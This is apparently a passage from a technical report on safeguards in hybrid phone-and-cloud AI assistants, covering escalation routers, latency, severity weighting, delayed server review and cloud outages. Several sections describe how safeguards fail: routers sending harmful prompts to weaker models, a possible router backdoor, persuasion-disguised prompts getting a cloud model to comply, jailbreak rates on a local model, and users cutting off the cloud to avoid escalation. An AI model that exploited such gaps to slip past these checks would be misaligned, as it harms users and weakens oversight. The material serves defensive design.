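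Testing safeguards separately can overestimate how well they work together, even when they run in series. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one small model and compared the assembled system with an estimate based on testing each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the real system than estimated. In one test, the system also wrongly refused 83% of the harmless prompts, against an estimate of 60%. Testers should therefore count harmful answers and wrongful refusals from the whole assistant, with the routing rule and both tiers running.

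### When the mix of requests changes

A rule that catches 90% of harmful requests in testing may catch far fewer after release. If r falls to 20% and the two models' error rates stay the same, the cloud model gives 20 harmful answers and the local model gives 1,200. The total of 1,220 is about five times the original total and not far below the 1,500 that the local model would give alone.

Yang's text patterns show how large such a drop can be. They missed 6.1% of the dangerous commands in one collection, which the developers had used to fill gaps in the patterns. In the outside collection, on subjects the patterns were not written for, they missed 52.9%, even though nobody was trying to evade them. If the rule in the worked example had these miss rates, there would be about 185 and 841 harmful answers, respectively.

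A change in traffic can also make a rule worse at predicting which requests the local model will mishandle. Bhatti and Vaddina tried to predict from the text of 393 harmful requests which models would respond harmfully. Their predictor's AUROC was 0.856 when the test requests came from categories it had seen in training, but 0.651 when the categories were new. A rule that relied on such predictions might then keep more of the requests that its local model mishandles, raising q_L while r falls.

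Bhatti and Vaddina also ran simulations in which a router sometimes chose a model other than the single best one in hindsight. These choices added 1.6 percentage points of harmful output on the requests that models handled best, and 33.2 points on those that most models mishandled. An average over all requests would hide that difference.

### When some harmful answers are much worse than others

So far every harmful answer has counted the same, whether it helped someone write a nasty message or take a fatal dose. To take severity into account, a designer can sort harmful requests into kinds, give each kind k a weight w_k, and add up the results:

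H_w = Σ w_k·π_k[r_k·q_C,k + (1 − r_k)·q_L,k]

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 harmful requests in the example could lead to severe harm. Design A is the original rule. Design B escalates all severe requests under a fixed policy but escalates fewer of the others. The two models' error rates are the same as before.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests escalated, of 500 | 350 | 500 |
| Other harmful requests escalated, of 4,500 | 4,150 | 3,850 |
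| Severe harmful answers | 52 | 10 |
| Other harmful answers | 188 | 272 |
| All harmful answers | 240 | 282 |
| Weighted total, with severe answers counted 20 times | 1,228 | 472 |

Design A gives fewer harmful answers, but design B is better if a severe answer is more than twice as bad as a non-severe one. B also escalates fewer harmful requests overall, so comparing the designs by r would also lead to the wrong choice. People may disagree about whether a severe answer is 10 or 100 times as bad, but B is better in both cases.

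Weighting errors by severity seems rare in routing research. The closest example with measurements is from flood monitoring, where a small model near the camera judges the water level and can pass an image to a larger one. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) notes that ordinary measures of routing error do not directly reflect safety, so it also reports the share of high-risk cases that the small model either recognizes or escalates. On unfamiliar data, the small model alone recognized 99.0% of high-risk cases, and escalation brought the share to 100%.

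That measure treats every escalation as a success. For an assistant, this would mean setting q_C to zero and reporting 150 harmful answers in the worked example instead of 240. Yang faced a similar choice, because some judges referred doubtful commands to a human reviewer. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as catching the command or missing it.

### How routers have treated harmful prompts

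Kassem and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of r. Besides the three open routers described earlier, they tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between a small and a large Llama model from Meta and the other between two Claude models from Anthropic. In the open routers, the weak model complied with every plain harmful prompt and the strong model refused them all, so the formula gives the last column directly.

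| Router | Plain harmful prompts sent to the stronger model | Harmful answers per 100 such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (open) | 4% | 96 |
| BERT (open) | 8% | 92 |
| Language model (open) | 48% | 52 |
| Random choice | 50% | 50 |
| Amazon's router for Meta models | 69.3% | Not measured |
| Amazon's router for Anthropic models | 10% | Not measured |

None of the open routers did better than random guessing, and two did far worse. With only 50 prompts, the difference between 48% and 50% is not meaningful, but 4% and 8% are much too low to be due to chance. The Amazon results show that a commercial product can have the same fault, but also that the fault is avoidable.

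The training data may be part of the cause. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples, and they suggest that someone could exploit this as a back door. A more innocent explanation may be that people who ask for something harmful and compare two answers vote for the model that complied, so each refusal would train the router to rate the stronger model poorly on such prompts.

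Escalation also fails when the cloud model complies with a harmful request. When Kassem and colleagues disguised the harmful prompts with persuasive arguments, GPT-4o complied with 60% of them, so even a router that sent every prompt to GPT-4o would not have prevented those answers.

All these tests ran on servers, and their results apply only partly to phones. The routers received only the text of the request, so the same router would make the same choices on a phone. However, the open router that reached 48% is a language model with 8 billion parameters, too large for most phones to run beside a local model. The BERT router would fit easily, but it sent only 8% to the stronger model.

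The weak model's 100% compliance is a poor guide to q_L on a phone, because Kassem and colleagues tested the model without the filters that a phone maker might add. CyCraft measured 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Apple's 2025 local tier. If the BERT router had kept 92% of harmful prompts on a device with that resistance, fewer than 1 in 100 harmful prompts would have led to a harmful answer. At the 13-in-50 success rate that CyCraft found for repeatedly rewritten requests, the figure would be about 24 in 100. CyCraft used different prompts and scoring, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the filters matter.

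The system built by Dahshan and colleagues is closer to a hybrid assistant, but it ran on a desktop computer with a graphics card, not on a phone. Its score of 8 out of 10 safety prompts comes from such a small sample that the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 44% to 97%. In the worked example, that range would mean anywhere from 135 to about 880 harmful answers. To measure an r of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester would need about 250 harmful prompts, and would still have to grade the answers to find q_L and q_C.

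## What escalation costs in time, energy and money

The rule in the worked example prevented 1,260 harmful answers in a million requests by sending 24,400 requests to the cloud. Those users had to wait for the network and the cloud model, and everyone else had to wait for the rule to run. The server also cost money.

### Adding up the delay

People can start reading while a model is still writing, so the delay that matters most is the time until the user sees the first word. Its possible parts are:

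- t_R, the time the router takes to choose a tier
- t_L, the time the local model takes
- t_S, the time a cascade takes to check the local model's draft
- t_N, the time the request and answer spend on the network
- t_C, the time in the cloud, which includes queueing for a processor as well as generating the answer

If p is the share of requests that the rule escalates, the expected delay with a router is

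t_R + (1 − p)·t_L + p·(t_N + t_C)

and with a cascade it is

t_L + t_S + p·(t_N + t_C)

The cascade adds the full t_L to every request because the local model drafts every answer, including those that the cloud model then replaces. Its t_L is also longer than a router's. A router chooses the tier before the answer is generated, so the phone can show the local model's words as they arrive, and t_L is the time to the first word. A cascade that checks the complete draft can't show any of it until the last word is generated, so t_L includes the time to generate the whole draft.

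In an invented example, an assistant escalates 10% of its requests, some because they are risky and others because they are hard. Routing takes 0.1 seconds. The local model needs 0.5 seconds for its first word and 4.3 seconds for a draft of 100 tokens, which takes another 0.4 seconds to check. The network adds 0.05 seconds. The cloud model usually starts its answer after 1 second, but one time in ten the server is busy and it takes 10 seconds, so t_C averages 1.9 seconds. The expected delays are:

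Router: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 1.9) = 0.745 seconds

Cascade: 4.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 1.9) = 4.895 seconds

| Requests | Delay with the router | Delay with the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, answered on the phone | 0.6 s | 4.7 s |
| 9%, escalated to a cloud model that is free | 1.15 s | 5.75 s |
| 1%, escalated when the server is busy | 10.15 s | 14.75 s |

Someone who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of waiting more than 10 seconds at least once, even though the router's average delay looks excellent and 99% of requests take no more than 1.15 seconds. Cutting the longest cloud delay from 10 seconds to 5 would lower the average by only 0.05 seconds.

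The slowest requests matter even more when the rule escalates by risk. A long wait affects 1% of all requests but 10% of the escalated ones, which include the overdose questions. Someone who gives up after 5 seconds never sees the better answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of commercial model services, recommends publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of delay. Testers of a hybrid assistant should calculate these percentiles for escalated requests alone.

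Younesi's results show that a summary figure can understate the delay for escalated actions. StepGate escalated 30.8% of actions and had a delay of 0.777 seconds, compared with 0.702 seconds for the local model alone. But the larger model's median time was 1.528 seconds, so the cascade formula gives about 1.2 seconds even without the time for the check. The 0.777-second figure is probably a median, which changes little when most actions stay local. Sending every action to the larger model took 2.255 seconds, and the escalated actions probably took about as long.

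### Measured delays

Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the time to the first word in their iPhone tests. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) did the same for 18 versions of small models on two older phones and a server. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (Rizvi, Heidemann and Plonka, 2025) studied the network using logs from a company that delivers web content from servers close to its users. *DiSCo* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) timed commercial cloud models, which newer ones have since replaced.

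| What the researchers timed | Hardware and model | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word on a phone | iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.47 s on average | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| First word on a phone | iPhone 14, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | 0.24 to 1.13 s | Guégain and Coignion |
| First word on a phone | Pixel 8, the same models | 0.48 to 1.41 s | Guégain and Coignion |
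| First word on a server, without the network | Nvidia A100, the same models, 100 prompts at once | 0.12 to 0.62 s | Guégain and Coignion |
| Mobile network round trip | Phones in the US, Germany, Spain and India | About 0.05 s at the median | Rizvi and colleagues |
| First word from a commercial service | GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers | 0.3 s, rising to several seconds at busy times | Sun and colleagues |

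These figures suggest that a phone with a small model can often start its answer about as quickly as a cloud service, but the phone's delay grows with the length of the prompt. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between prompt length and the time to the first word for a model on dedicated hardware, and a correlation close to zero for four cloud services. Escalation therefore adds relatively little time late in a long conversation, when the local model is slowest.

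Heat and software settings also affect t_L. At the speeds Tummalapalli and colleagues recorded, a 100-token draft would take under 3 seconds on a cool iPhone and almost 5 on a hot one. On a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, the same model took 91 seconds to produce its first word, because the researchers had set the software to read the prompt in small pieces to avoid overheating. They warn that this delay doesn't reflect what the chip can do.

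The network usually accounts for a small part of the delay, but even the fastest round trip took more than a tenth of a second for about 15% of the American and Indian devices that Rizvi and colleagues studied. A large model may also run in a data centre much farther away than a web company's nearest server, and opening a new secure connection usually takes several round trips. Movement can add to the delay as well. In an indoor 5G test from *TARMM* (2026), the 99th-percentile delay rose from 40 to 124 milliseconds when the phone moved across the building. *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026) found rare stalls of several seconds on a 5G modem, though the smartphone in the same test was much steadier.

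An escalated request can spend far longer in the server's queue than on the network. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes filling the wait with a few words from a tiny local model, gives typical ranges from earlier work of 0.05 to over 0.5 seconds for the network, 0.1 to over 4 seconds for queueing, and 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for the cloud model to read the prompt. Designers who want to shorten the longest waits should therefore first check whether the server has spare capacity.

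Apple does not seem to have published latency figures for Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports only that devices without enough memory for the best local model get many features through PCC "with higher latency". The standard iPhone 17 is one of these devices, so two people with phones of the same generation may have different waits for the same feature.

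Guard models vary even more in speed. LiteLMGuard's prompt filter took about 0.14 seconds and MobileGrail's guard took 4.7 seconds. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) gives a rough idea of the times in between, though its small models were doing a different mobile task, judging a person's stress from health data. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters answered in 0.37 to 0.47 seconds, the 1.7-billion-parameter version took up to 2.43 seconds, and a 2-billion-parameter Granite model took up to 3.18 seconds. A guard that only has to output "safe" or "unsafe" might be faster.

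### Energy and price

A local answer uses the phone's battery, and an escalated one mostly uses the server's electricity. Servers can be efficient because they process many users' prompts together (batching). When Guégain and Coignion moved a model from a phone to a batching server, energy per token fell by an average of 65% for the Pixel 8 and 48% for the iPhone 14. A server that handled one prompt at a time used more energy than either phone.

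They ran the same small models on every machine, but a hybrid assistant usually escalates to a much larger model. Escalation may therefore save battery while using more energy overall. The phone figures may be too high for built-in assistants. According to *EnerInfer* (2026), most commercial systems run on a phone's neural processing unit, a chip that uses much less energy for this work than a graphics processor.

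Escalating a single question uses very little battery. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate that a full charge of an iPhone 16 Pro would cover about 400 answers of 819 tokens each. At that rate, a cascade that discards a 100-token draft wastes about 0.03% of the battery. A guard that checks every request uses more energy over a day, especially if it is a large model. Guégain and Coignion found that, on average, the larger model in a family used 132% more energy per token than the smaller one.

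They also estimate that a token generated on a phone causes 5 to 7 times the greenhouse gas emissions of one from a batching server. Most of that comes from making the phone, because they assume that heavy use wears out the battery and leads people to replace the whole device. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, and many people replace their phones for other reasons.

The cost in money is easier to calculate, since a developer typically pays a cloud provider for each token and pays nothing for a local answer. If an escalation costs 0.2 cents, the 24,400 escalations in the earlier example would cost $48.80, or about 4 cents for each harmful answer prevented. Needless escalations also use up any daily quota the provider sets.

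In this section's example, an escalation adds an average of 1.45 seconds to the wait for the first word, so the 24,400 escalations add 28 seconds of waiting for each harmful answer prevented. All million users also wait 0.1 seconds for the router, which adds another 79 seconds for each harmful answer prevented. With a guard as slow as MobileGrail's, the router would add about an hour instead. A faster guard would therefore save more time in total than a faster cloud model, although only a faster cloud model can shorten the longest waits.

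### When a delay limit changes safety

Suppose a product team requires the first word to appear within a second. In the example with a router, the local model meets this limit and the cloud model doesn't. The designer could raise the escalation threshold so that fewer people wait for the cloud model. If the share of harmful requests that are escalated fell from 90% to 80% as a result, harmful answers in the earlier example would rise from 240 to 380. People whose requests were still escalated would wait just as long as before.

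The threshold formula can include this trade-off, because delay is part of the harm done by a needless escalation. In the earlier calculation, that harm was 1 unit and the threshold was 0.02. If the team counted delay and price together as 2 units, the threshold would be 0.04. Using the formula is better than setting an arbitrary limit because the team has to state how much harm it would accept to save a second.

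A smaller guard shortens the wait for every request. The loss in safety may be modest, as it was on average between the two sizes of Llama Guard, but the designer needs to know how many dangerous requests the smaller guard misses at the chosen threshold.

A cascade can also show the draft before the check finishes. In the example, this would cut the delay from 4.7 seconds to 0.5, but the user could read and act on an unchecked answer.

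A time limit on the cloud model can increase harmful answers, just as a worse escalation rule would. If the phone used the local model's answer whenever the cloud took longer than 5 seconds, the local model would answer a tenth of the escalated harmful requests, and harmful answers would rise from 240 to 366.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Designers can save time without simply weakening the check, but each method exposes something different.

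| Method | What leaves the device | What the user may see before the system finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Run both tiers at once | Every request | Nothing if the phone holds back both answers until the rule decides; part or all of the local answer if the first to arrive is shown |
| Check the answer as it streams | Nothing with a local guard; the request and the text so far with a server guard | Every passage that the guard has already passed |
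| Delay only high-stakes requests | Only the requests that the rule escalates | The whole local answer, if the first quick check missed the danger |

In the example, running both models at once would save only 0.1 seconds with a router, which would make its decision while the models prepared their answers. A cascade would gain more, because the cloud model's answer could be ready by the time the draft failed its check. The usual delay for an escalated request would fall from 5.75 seconds to 4.7, and the longest from 14.75 to 10.05. But the phone would have to send every request to the cloud, which would multiply the server bill by ten and give up much of the privacy of a local model.

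Sun and colleagues built such a system, DiSCo, which shows whichever answer starts first. They tested it with recorded delays from four cloud services and three combinations of phone and small model. It cut the 99th-percentile time to the first word by up to 52% compared with choosing a tier at random, though it made no difference in one setup. They designed it for tasks where the local model is accurate enough. It would be a poor safety rule, since the faster answer is not necessarily the safer one. When server costs are the main concern, DiSCo also keeps short prompts, such as the paracetamol question, on the phone. It can also move a half-written answer to the cheaper machine, so a weaker model might finish medical advice that a stronger one had begun.

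Checking the answer as it streams shortens the wait, because the local model writes faster than the user reads. Sun and colleagues put typical reading speed at 4 to 5 tokens a second, while the local model in the example writes about 26. A guard could check 20 tokens at a time and release the first passage after about 1.7 seconds, instead of holding the whole draft for 4.7 seconds. The phone would then need about 1.2 seconds to write and check the next passage, while the user would need at least 4 seconds to read the first. In practice, the guard and the local model would slow each other down, and checking five passages would use more energy than checking one draft.

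The guard also has to check each passage before the answer is complete. It might pass "You can take two more tablets" because a warning about cold remedies could follow. If the warning never comes, the guard can stop the answer only after the user has read the dangerous part. Holding the first passage longer would help but would lose some of the time saved.

An assistant can limit delays to high-stakes requests by first running a quick check, such as a list of drug names or a probe, and sending only the flagged requests to a slower guard or the cloud. If the slower guard took 1.2 seconds and the quick check flagged 20% of requests, the guard would add an average of 0.24 seconds per request. People asking about an overdose may also accept a short delay more readily than people setting a timer, especially if the assistant tells them it is checking.

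This seems the best starting point for most assistants, because most ordinary requests stay fast and never leave the phone. Like the escalation rule, the quick check needs a low threshold, because a risky request it misses is passed to neither the slower guard nor the cloud model.

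## Server review after the local model has answered

When the quick check misses a risky request, asynchronous review can still find the local model's bad answer. The review doesn't make the user wait longer, but how much harm it prevents depends on how soon the server reacts.

Take the paracetamol question again, with the speeds from the earlier timing example and an invented 1.5 seconds for the server's check:

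1. After 0.6 seconds, the first word of the local model's answer appears.
2. After 4.4 seconds, the answer is complete, and the phone uploads a copy of it with the question.
3. After about 6 seconds, a large guard model on the server finds that the answer overlooked the cold remedy.
4. The phone shows a correction.

A person needs 20 to 25 seconds to read an answer of this length, so the correction would arrive before they finished. But if the answer begins "Yes, you can take two more tablets now", they would read the harmful part in about two seconds. The correction would also arrive later if the phone didn't upload the answer at once or the server was busy.

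The phone could upload a summary instead of a copy, which would reveal less about the user. But as with Chrome's scam detector, the server would depend on what the local model had detected, and a summary such as "User asked about a painkiller dose" is too vague to reveal a problem. The server also needs a way to reach the user afterwards, which is harder on a system such as PCC that may not keep user data.

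### What each reaction can undo

Once the server has found a harmful answer, it can react in several ways.

| Reaction | What it can achieve | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer | The user learns the right dose before taking anything | The user has already taken the tablets, or has closed the app |
| Retract the answer | Dangerous text disappears before the user reads it | The user has read, copied or photographed it |
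| Warn the user | The user stops, or gets medical help sooner | The user doesn't notice the warning |
| Restrict the account | Someone with a harmful project gets no more help | The first answer was all they needed |
| Update the local rules | Other people's phones escalate similar requests | The phone doesn't download the update |

None of these reverses an injury, but a correction or a warning can still limit one when the harm develops slowly. A paracetamol overdose damages the liver over hours and days, and the antidote works best when doctors give it early, so a warning an hour after someone takes the tablets could still help a great deal. It would help much less an hour after someone has mixed two cleaning products and breathed the gas.

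The right reaction also depends on whether the request was high-stakes or harmful. Someone who asked about a dose in good faith needs a correction, because if the answer were only deleted, they might remember "two more tablets" without learning that it was wrong. Retracting the answer and restricting the account make more sense when someone asked how to make a poison, since a correction could give them more accurate instructions. However, the user may have already taken a screenshot, and the local model may keep answering unless the phone also enforces the restriction.

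An assistant's actions are often harder to undo than its text answers. A correction can change what the user believes, but it can't make someone forget an email they have read. The assistant can delete a calendar entry it created by mistake and leave almost no trace, but it may need the agreement of the bank and the recipient to reverse a payment, and it can't recover a permanently deleted file.

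Designers can avoid some of this by delaying the action but not the reply. The assistant might tell the user that an email will go out in 15 seconds, then cancel it if the server objects in that time. The user doesn't have to wait, and the server can still review the email before it is sent. For payments and permanent deletions, the assistant should wait for the server's verdict however long it takes. StepGate's risk tiers, which already separate saving a draft email from sending one, would be a reasonable guide to which actions need this.

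### Filters that run while the answer appears

Cloud providers already offer asynchronous checks on text that models write on their servers. By default, Microsoft's Azure service filters each passage of an answer before showing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an alternative, Asynchronous Filter, which sends every token to the user immediately and runs the same filters in the background. If the filters find a violation, the service stops the answer. Microsoft guarantees that the service will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

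A thousand characters of English is roughly 250 tokens and takes most of a minute to read. The 100-token paracetamol answer is less than half that long, so the service could show all of it before flagging it and still keep its guarantee. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted text stops the answer with a message covering 991 characters, all of which the service has already sent.

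The developer is responsible for removing that text from the screen. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal tools and creative writing, where speed matters and the app can delete what it has already displayed. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Developers who choose the asynchronous mode may also lose some legal protection, because Microsoft's customer copyright commitment may not cover material that the filter flags late.

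Microsoft (2023) restricted the mode to "approved, trusted customers" because harmful text might get through. The mode is now open to all customers, although the 1,000-character window is the same as in 2024.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar choice. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the asynchronous mode adds no delay, but users may see inappropriate text until the scan finishes, and the filter then blocks only the passages that follow. AWS also can't mask sensitive information in this mode. A bank-card number would already be on the screen when the filter found it. OpenAI similarly warns that if a developer turns on streaming in its Guardrails software, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger."

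All three companies make the slower, safer mode the default. But tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes showing text first and cancelling it later as the common choice, and calls it "stream-then-regret". The Microsoft and AWS guides don't give figures for how often users see harmful text. A hybrid assistant would probably show it more often than either company's system, because the local model's answer has to reach the server before the check can start.

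### An answer that two models write

Cheng and colleagues' system has much less text to retract if the local model makes a mistake, because that model writes only the first few words. They designed it for smartwatches and smart glasses, which can't run even the small models that phones use. The largest versions have just under 30 million parameters. On a small computer board, the 28-million-parameter version produced its first four words in 55 milliseconds. The device shows these opening words at once, and a cloud model continues from them, in mid-sentence if necessary.

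The cloud model can't withdraw the opener, so Cheng and colleagues instruct it to continue without repeating, quoting or contradicting those words, and to add a correction if the opener is wrong. Longer openers are wrong more often. A cloud model with 235 billion parameters corrected 3.7% of four-word openers, 8.4% of eight-word openers and 16.4% of sixteen-word openers. One sixteen-word opener, for example, put Seattle's population at 37 million.

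Cheng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to rank three styles of correction. The volunteers liked a smooth change of direction best, a joke nearly as well, and a new line beginning "Correction:" least. The published examples are harmless slips, such as starting to give the size of Seattle's Space Needle when the user had asked its age. For high-stakes subjects, Cheng and colleagues favour the explicit correction. They are surely right, because a product team that followed user ratings would choose the style that someone about to take medication could most easily miss.

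A separate safety test used 80 prompts that an assistant should not answer directly, taken from earlier research on attacking code-completion tools. The 28-million-parameter model wrote the openers and the 235-billion-parameter model continued them.

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| The local model explicitly refused | 31 |
| The local model did not refuse, and the cloud model steered the answer to a harmless response | 33 |
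| Neither happened | 16 |
| Total | 80 |

The local model refused to help hack into an email account but began giving instructions for cracking a piece of software. The cloud model's harmless responses included refusals, safety advice and answers too vague to act on. The cloud model could sometimes change direction within a sentence. In another example from the paper, a user asks for the best way to pirate music. The local model begins "The best way to get individual tracks in", and the cloud model continues "nice quality is to purchase them legally".

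The cloud model's job is easier in this live handover than in asynchronous review. Every request goes to the cloud, so no escalation rule can miss one. The cloud model also takes over while the answer is still a fragment and writes nearly all of it, whereas a reviewing server can only react to a finished answer that the user may have read. The cloud model's success with 33 of the 49 remaining prompts therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many harmful answers a later review would catch or repair.

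Even a few committed words can harm the user. "Yes, you can take two more tablets now" is eight words long, within the range that Cheng and colleagues recommend. If the connection failed right after those words, the user would be left with a complete and dangerous answer.

The sample is small. The 16 prompts are 20% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 30%. The cloud model succeeded in 33 of 49 cases (67%), with an interval of 53% to 79%. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how the cloud model handled the same prompts without an opener, so we can't tell whether it would have failed on the 16 anyway or whether the openers led it to finish what the local model had started. The second explanation is plausible, given the instruction not to contradict the opener.

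The paper also does not report whether the 31 refusals were still refusals after the cloud model continued them, how harmful the 16 remaining answers were, or how often the system wrongly refused harmless prompts. All 80 prompts were requests the system should refuse, so the test does not show how it handles sincere medical questions.

### Apple's abandoned plan to check photos

Apple once designed a much slower kind of server review. In August 2021 it announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The checking began on the phone and finished on the server. As Apple (2021) explained, it would have worked like this:

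1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it. This is a code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture.
2. The phone compares the code with an encrypted database of codes for known abuse images. The encryption prevents the phone from learning whether the photo matches.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" that contains the result.
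4. If an account exceeds a threshold of matches, initially 30, Apple's servers can decrypt the vouchers for the matching photos and see a low-resolution copy of each.
5. Human reviewers look at the copies. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organization.

The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's documents on a further safeguard. Before anyone looked at the pictures, the server would have checked them with a second, independent hash, in case someone had altered innocent photos to trigger false matches.

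The threshold protected people from false matches. Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with the database and found 3 false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a person with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of a false match, which is far too high if one match can make someone lose their account. With a threshold of 30 matches, Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion.

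An assistant that restricted accounts after 30 flagged requests would be far less accurate than that, because judging a new piece of text is much harder than recognizing a copy of a known picture. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, the rate used earlier for the escalation rule. Someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests will collect 20 false flags on average, and about 2% of such people will reach 30 even if the errors fall at random. In practice they wouldn't, and a nurse who asks about drugs every day would reach the threshold long before most people did. A threshold of any size is also useless when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

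Many people objected to Apple's plan on other grounds. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) criticized the plan's implications for users' privacy within weeks of the announcement. *Apple details reasons to abandon CSAM-scanning tool, more controversy ensues* (Newman, 2023) reports that Apple paused the project in September 2021, after digital rights groups and researchers warned that others would inevitably abuse the tool to compromise the privacy and security of all iCloud users. Apple dropped the project in December 2022. According to Cult of Mac, Apple said at the time only that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

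Apple gave fuller reasons the following August, when the campaign group Heat Initiative pressed it to revive the plan. In its reply, Apple (2023) argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It also feared that a tool for finding one kind of content would lead to demands to search for others, such as political activity, and to search encrypted messages as well as photos. Finally, it cited cases on other platforms where scanning had harmed people who had only shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

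Apple had tried to address some of these worries in its 2021 design. The database would have contained only codes that at least two child safety organizations, under different governments, had submitted separately, and it would have been the same on every phone worldwide. These measures could stop one government from quietly adding the code for a picture of a banned leaflet, but they couldn't stop governments from passing laws that required Apple to change the design, which is closer to what the company said it feared in 2023.

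Apple went ahead with Communication Safety, which detects nudity in pictures that a child receives or tries to send, and offers help at that moment. All the processing happens on the device, so Apple never sees the pictures. By 2023 the feature was on by default for children's accounts.

Apple's objections would apply more strongly to the review of an assistant's answers. Apple's servers could not have read anything about an account until it exceeded the threshold, but a server checking whether advice about medication is safe has to read at least a summary of the conversation the first time.

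### How long harmful answers go uncorrected

A simple measure of what a delay costs is

exposure = harmful answers per hour × hours until the reaction

This gives the average number of harmful answers waiting for a reaction at any moment. In the worked example, missed escalations led to 150 harmful answers on phones for every million requests. If the million requests arrive over a day, that is 6.25 harmful answers an hour. To see how many people a reaction might help, suppose that half of the users who will act on a harmful answer do so within 5 minutes, half of the rest within the next 5, and so on.

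| Time until the reaction | Exposure | Users reached before they act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 6.25 | Almost none |
| 1 day | 150 | Almost none |

Cutting the delay from a day to an hour reduces exposure by 96%, but in this example it helps few people other than those whose injury is still treatable. Designers should find out how quickly people act on each kind of answer before setting a target delay. The server needs to respond to advice about tonight's tablets within a minute or two, but advice about next month's tax return can wait until the morning.

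Reviewing every answer is expensive and produces many false alarms. If the server's guard caught 90% of the 150 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, it would send 135 justified corrections and about 19,500 mistaken ones. Users would soon learn to ignore the corrections. The server needs much stronger evidence to contradict an answer than the phone needs to escalate a request, because a needless escalation delays the user by a second, while a mistaken correction makes them trust the next one less.

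The server could review a random sample instead. With a 1% sample and the same guard, it would react to only one or two of the 150 harmful answers, so sampling does almost nothing for the people who received them. Its use is in finding faults that affect many people. If s is the share of answers in the sample and d is the share of harmful ones that the guard catches, the number of harmful answers up to and including the first one caught is, on average,

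1 / (s × d) = 1 / (0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 111

If one gap in the escalation rule caused all the harmful answers, the server would find its first example after about 18 hours. If a corrected rule then took three days to reach the phones, the gap would have led to more than 560 harmful answers by then. The server could find the gap sooner by sampling medical conversations more heavily, and the corrected rule would reach phones faster if it were sent as a small file instead of with the next version of the operating system.

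To save battery and mobile data, a phone might also wait until it is charging on Wi-Fi to upload its answers. Suppose the server reacts to 90% of harmful answers after 1 minute and to 8% after 5 hours, and never receives the other 2%. The average delay for those it receives is about 25 minutes, although each delay is either 1 minute or 5 hours. Reporting the share of answers that the server judges within a minute, within an hour and within a day would be more informative.

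The 2% matter disproportionately because the time until the reaction has no limit, so their exposure keeps growing. Some come from phones that were lost or broken before they reconnected, some from places with hardly any signal, and some from people who block the upload on purpose. They are also missing from the server's statistics, so the review will look more complete than it is. A phone that reconnects after a week can report how many answers it gave in the meantime. For phones that never reconnect, the developer can only estimate the number from how much each was used before its last connection.

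## What happens when the cloud cannot be reached

Every phone sometimes loses its connection to the cloud, and phones that never reconnect are the extreme case. The escalation rule can still flag the paracetamol question, but the larger model can't answer it, so the designer has to decide in advance what the phone should do.

### Six ways to lose the cloud

| Cause | Typical length | Can the user bring it about? |
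|---|---|---|
| No signal | Minutes to days | Yes, by going somewhere remote |
| Flight mode | A few hours | Yes, with one tap |
| Server failure | Minutes to hours | Not easily |
| The company doesn't offer the service in the region | Months or longer | Only by travelling |
| The user has spent the daily quota | Up to a day | Yes, by making several hundred requests |
| Someone blocks the connection | As long as they like | Yes, and so can whoever runs the network |

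AI features can be unavailable in entire countries. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* announced that iPhones and iPads in the European Union would not get Siri AI with iOS 27, though Macs there would, because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* added that China would get neither Siri AI nor Apple's other new AI features. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asked whether an app in these places should run only on the device, use another company's cloud model, or switch its AI features off.

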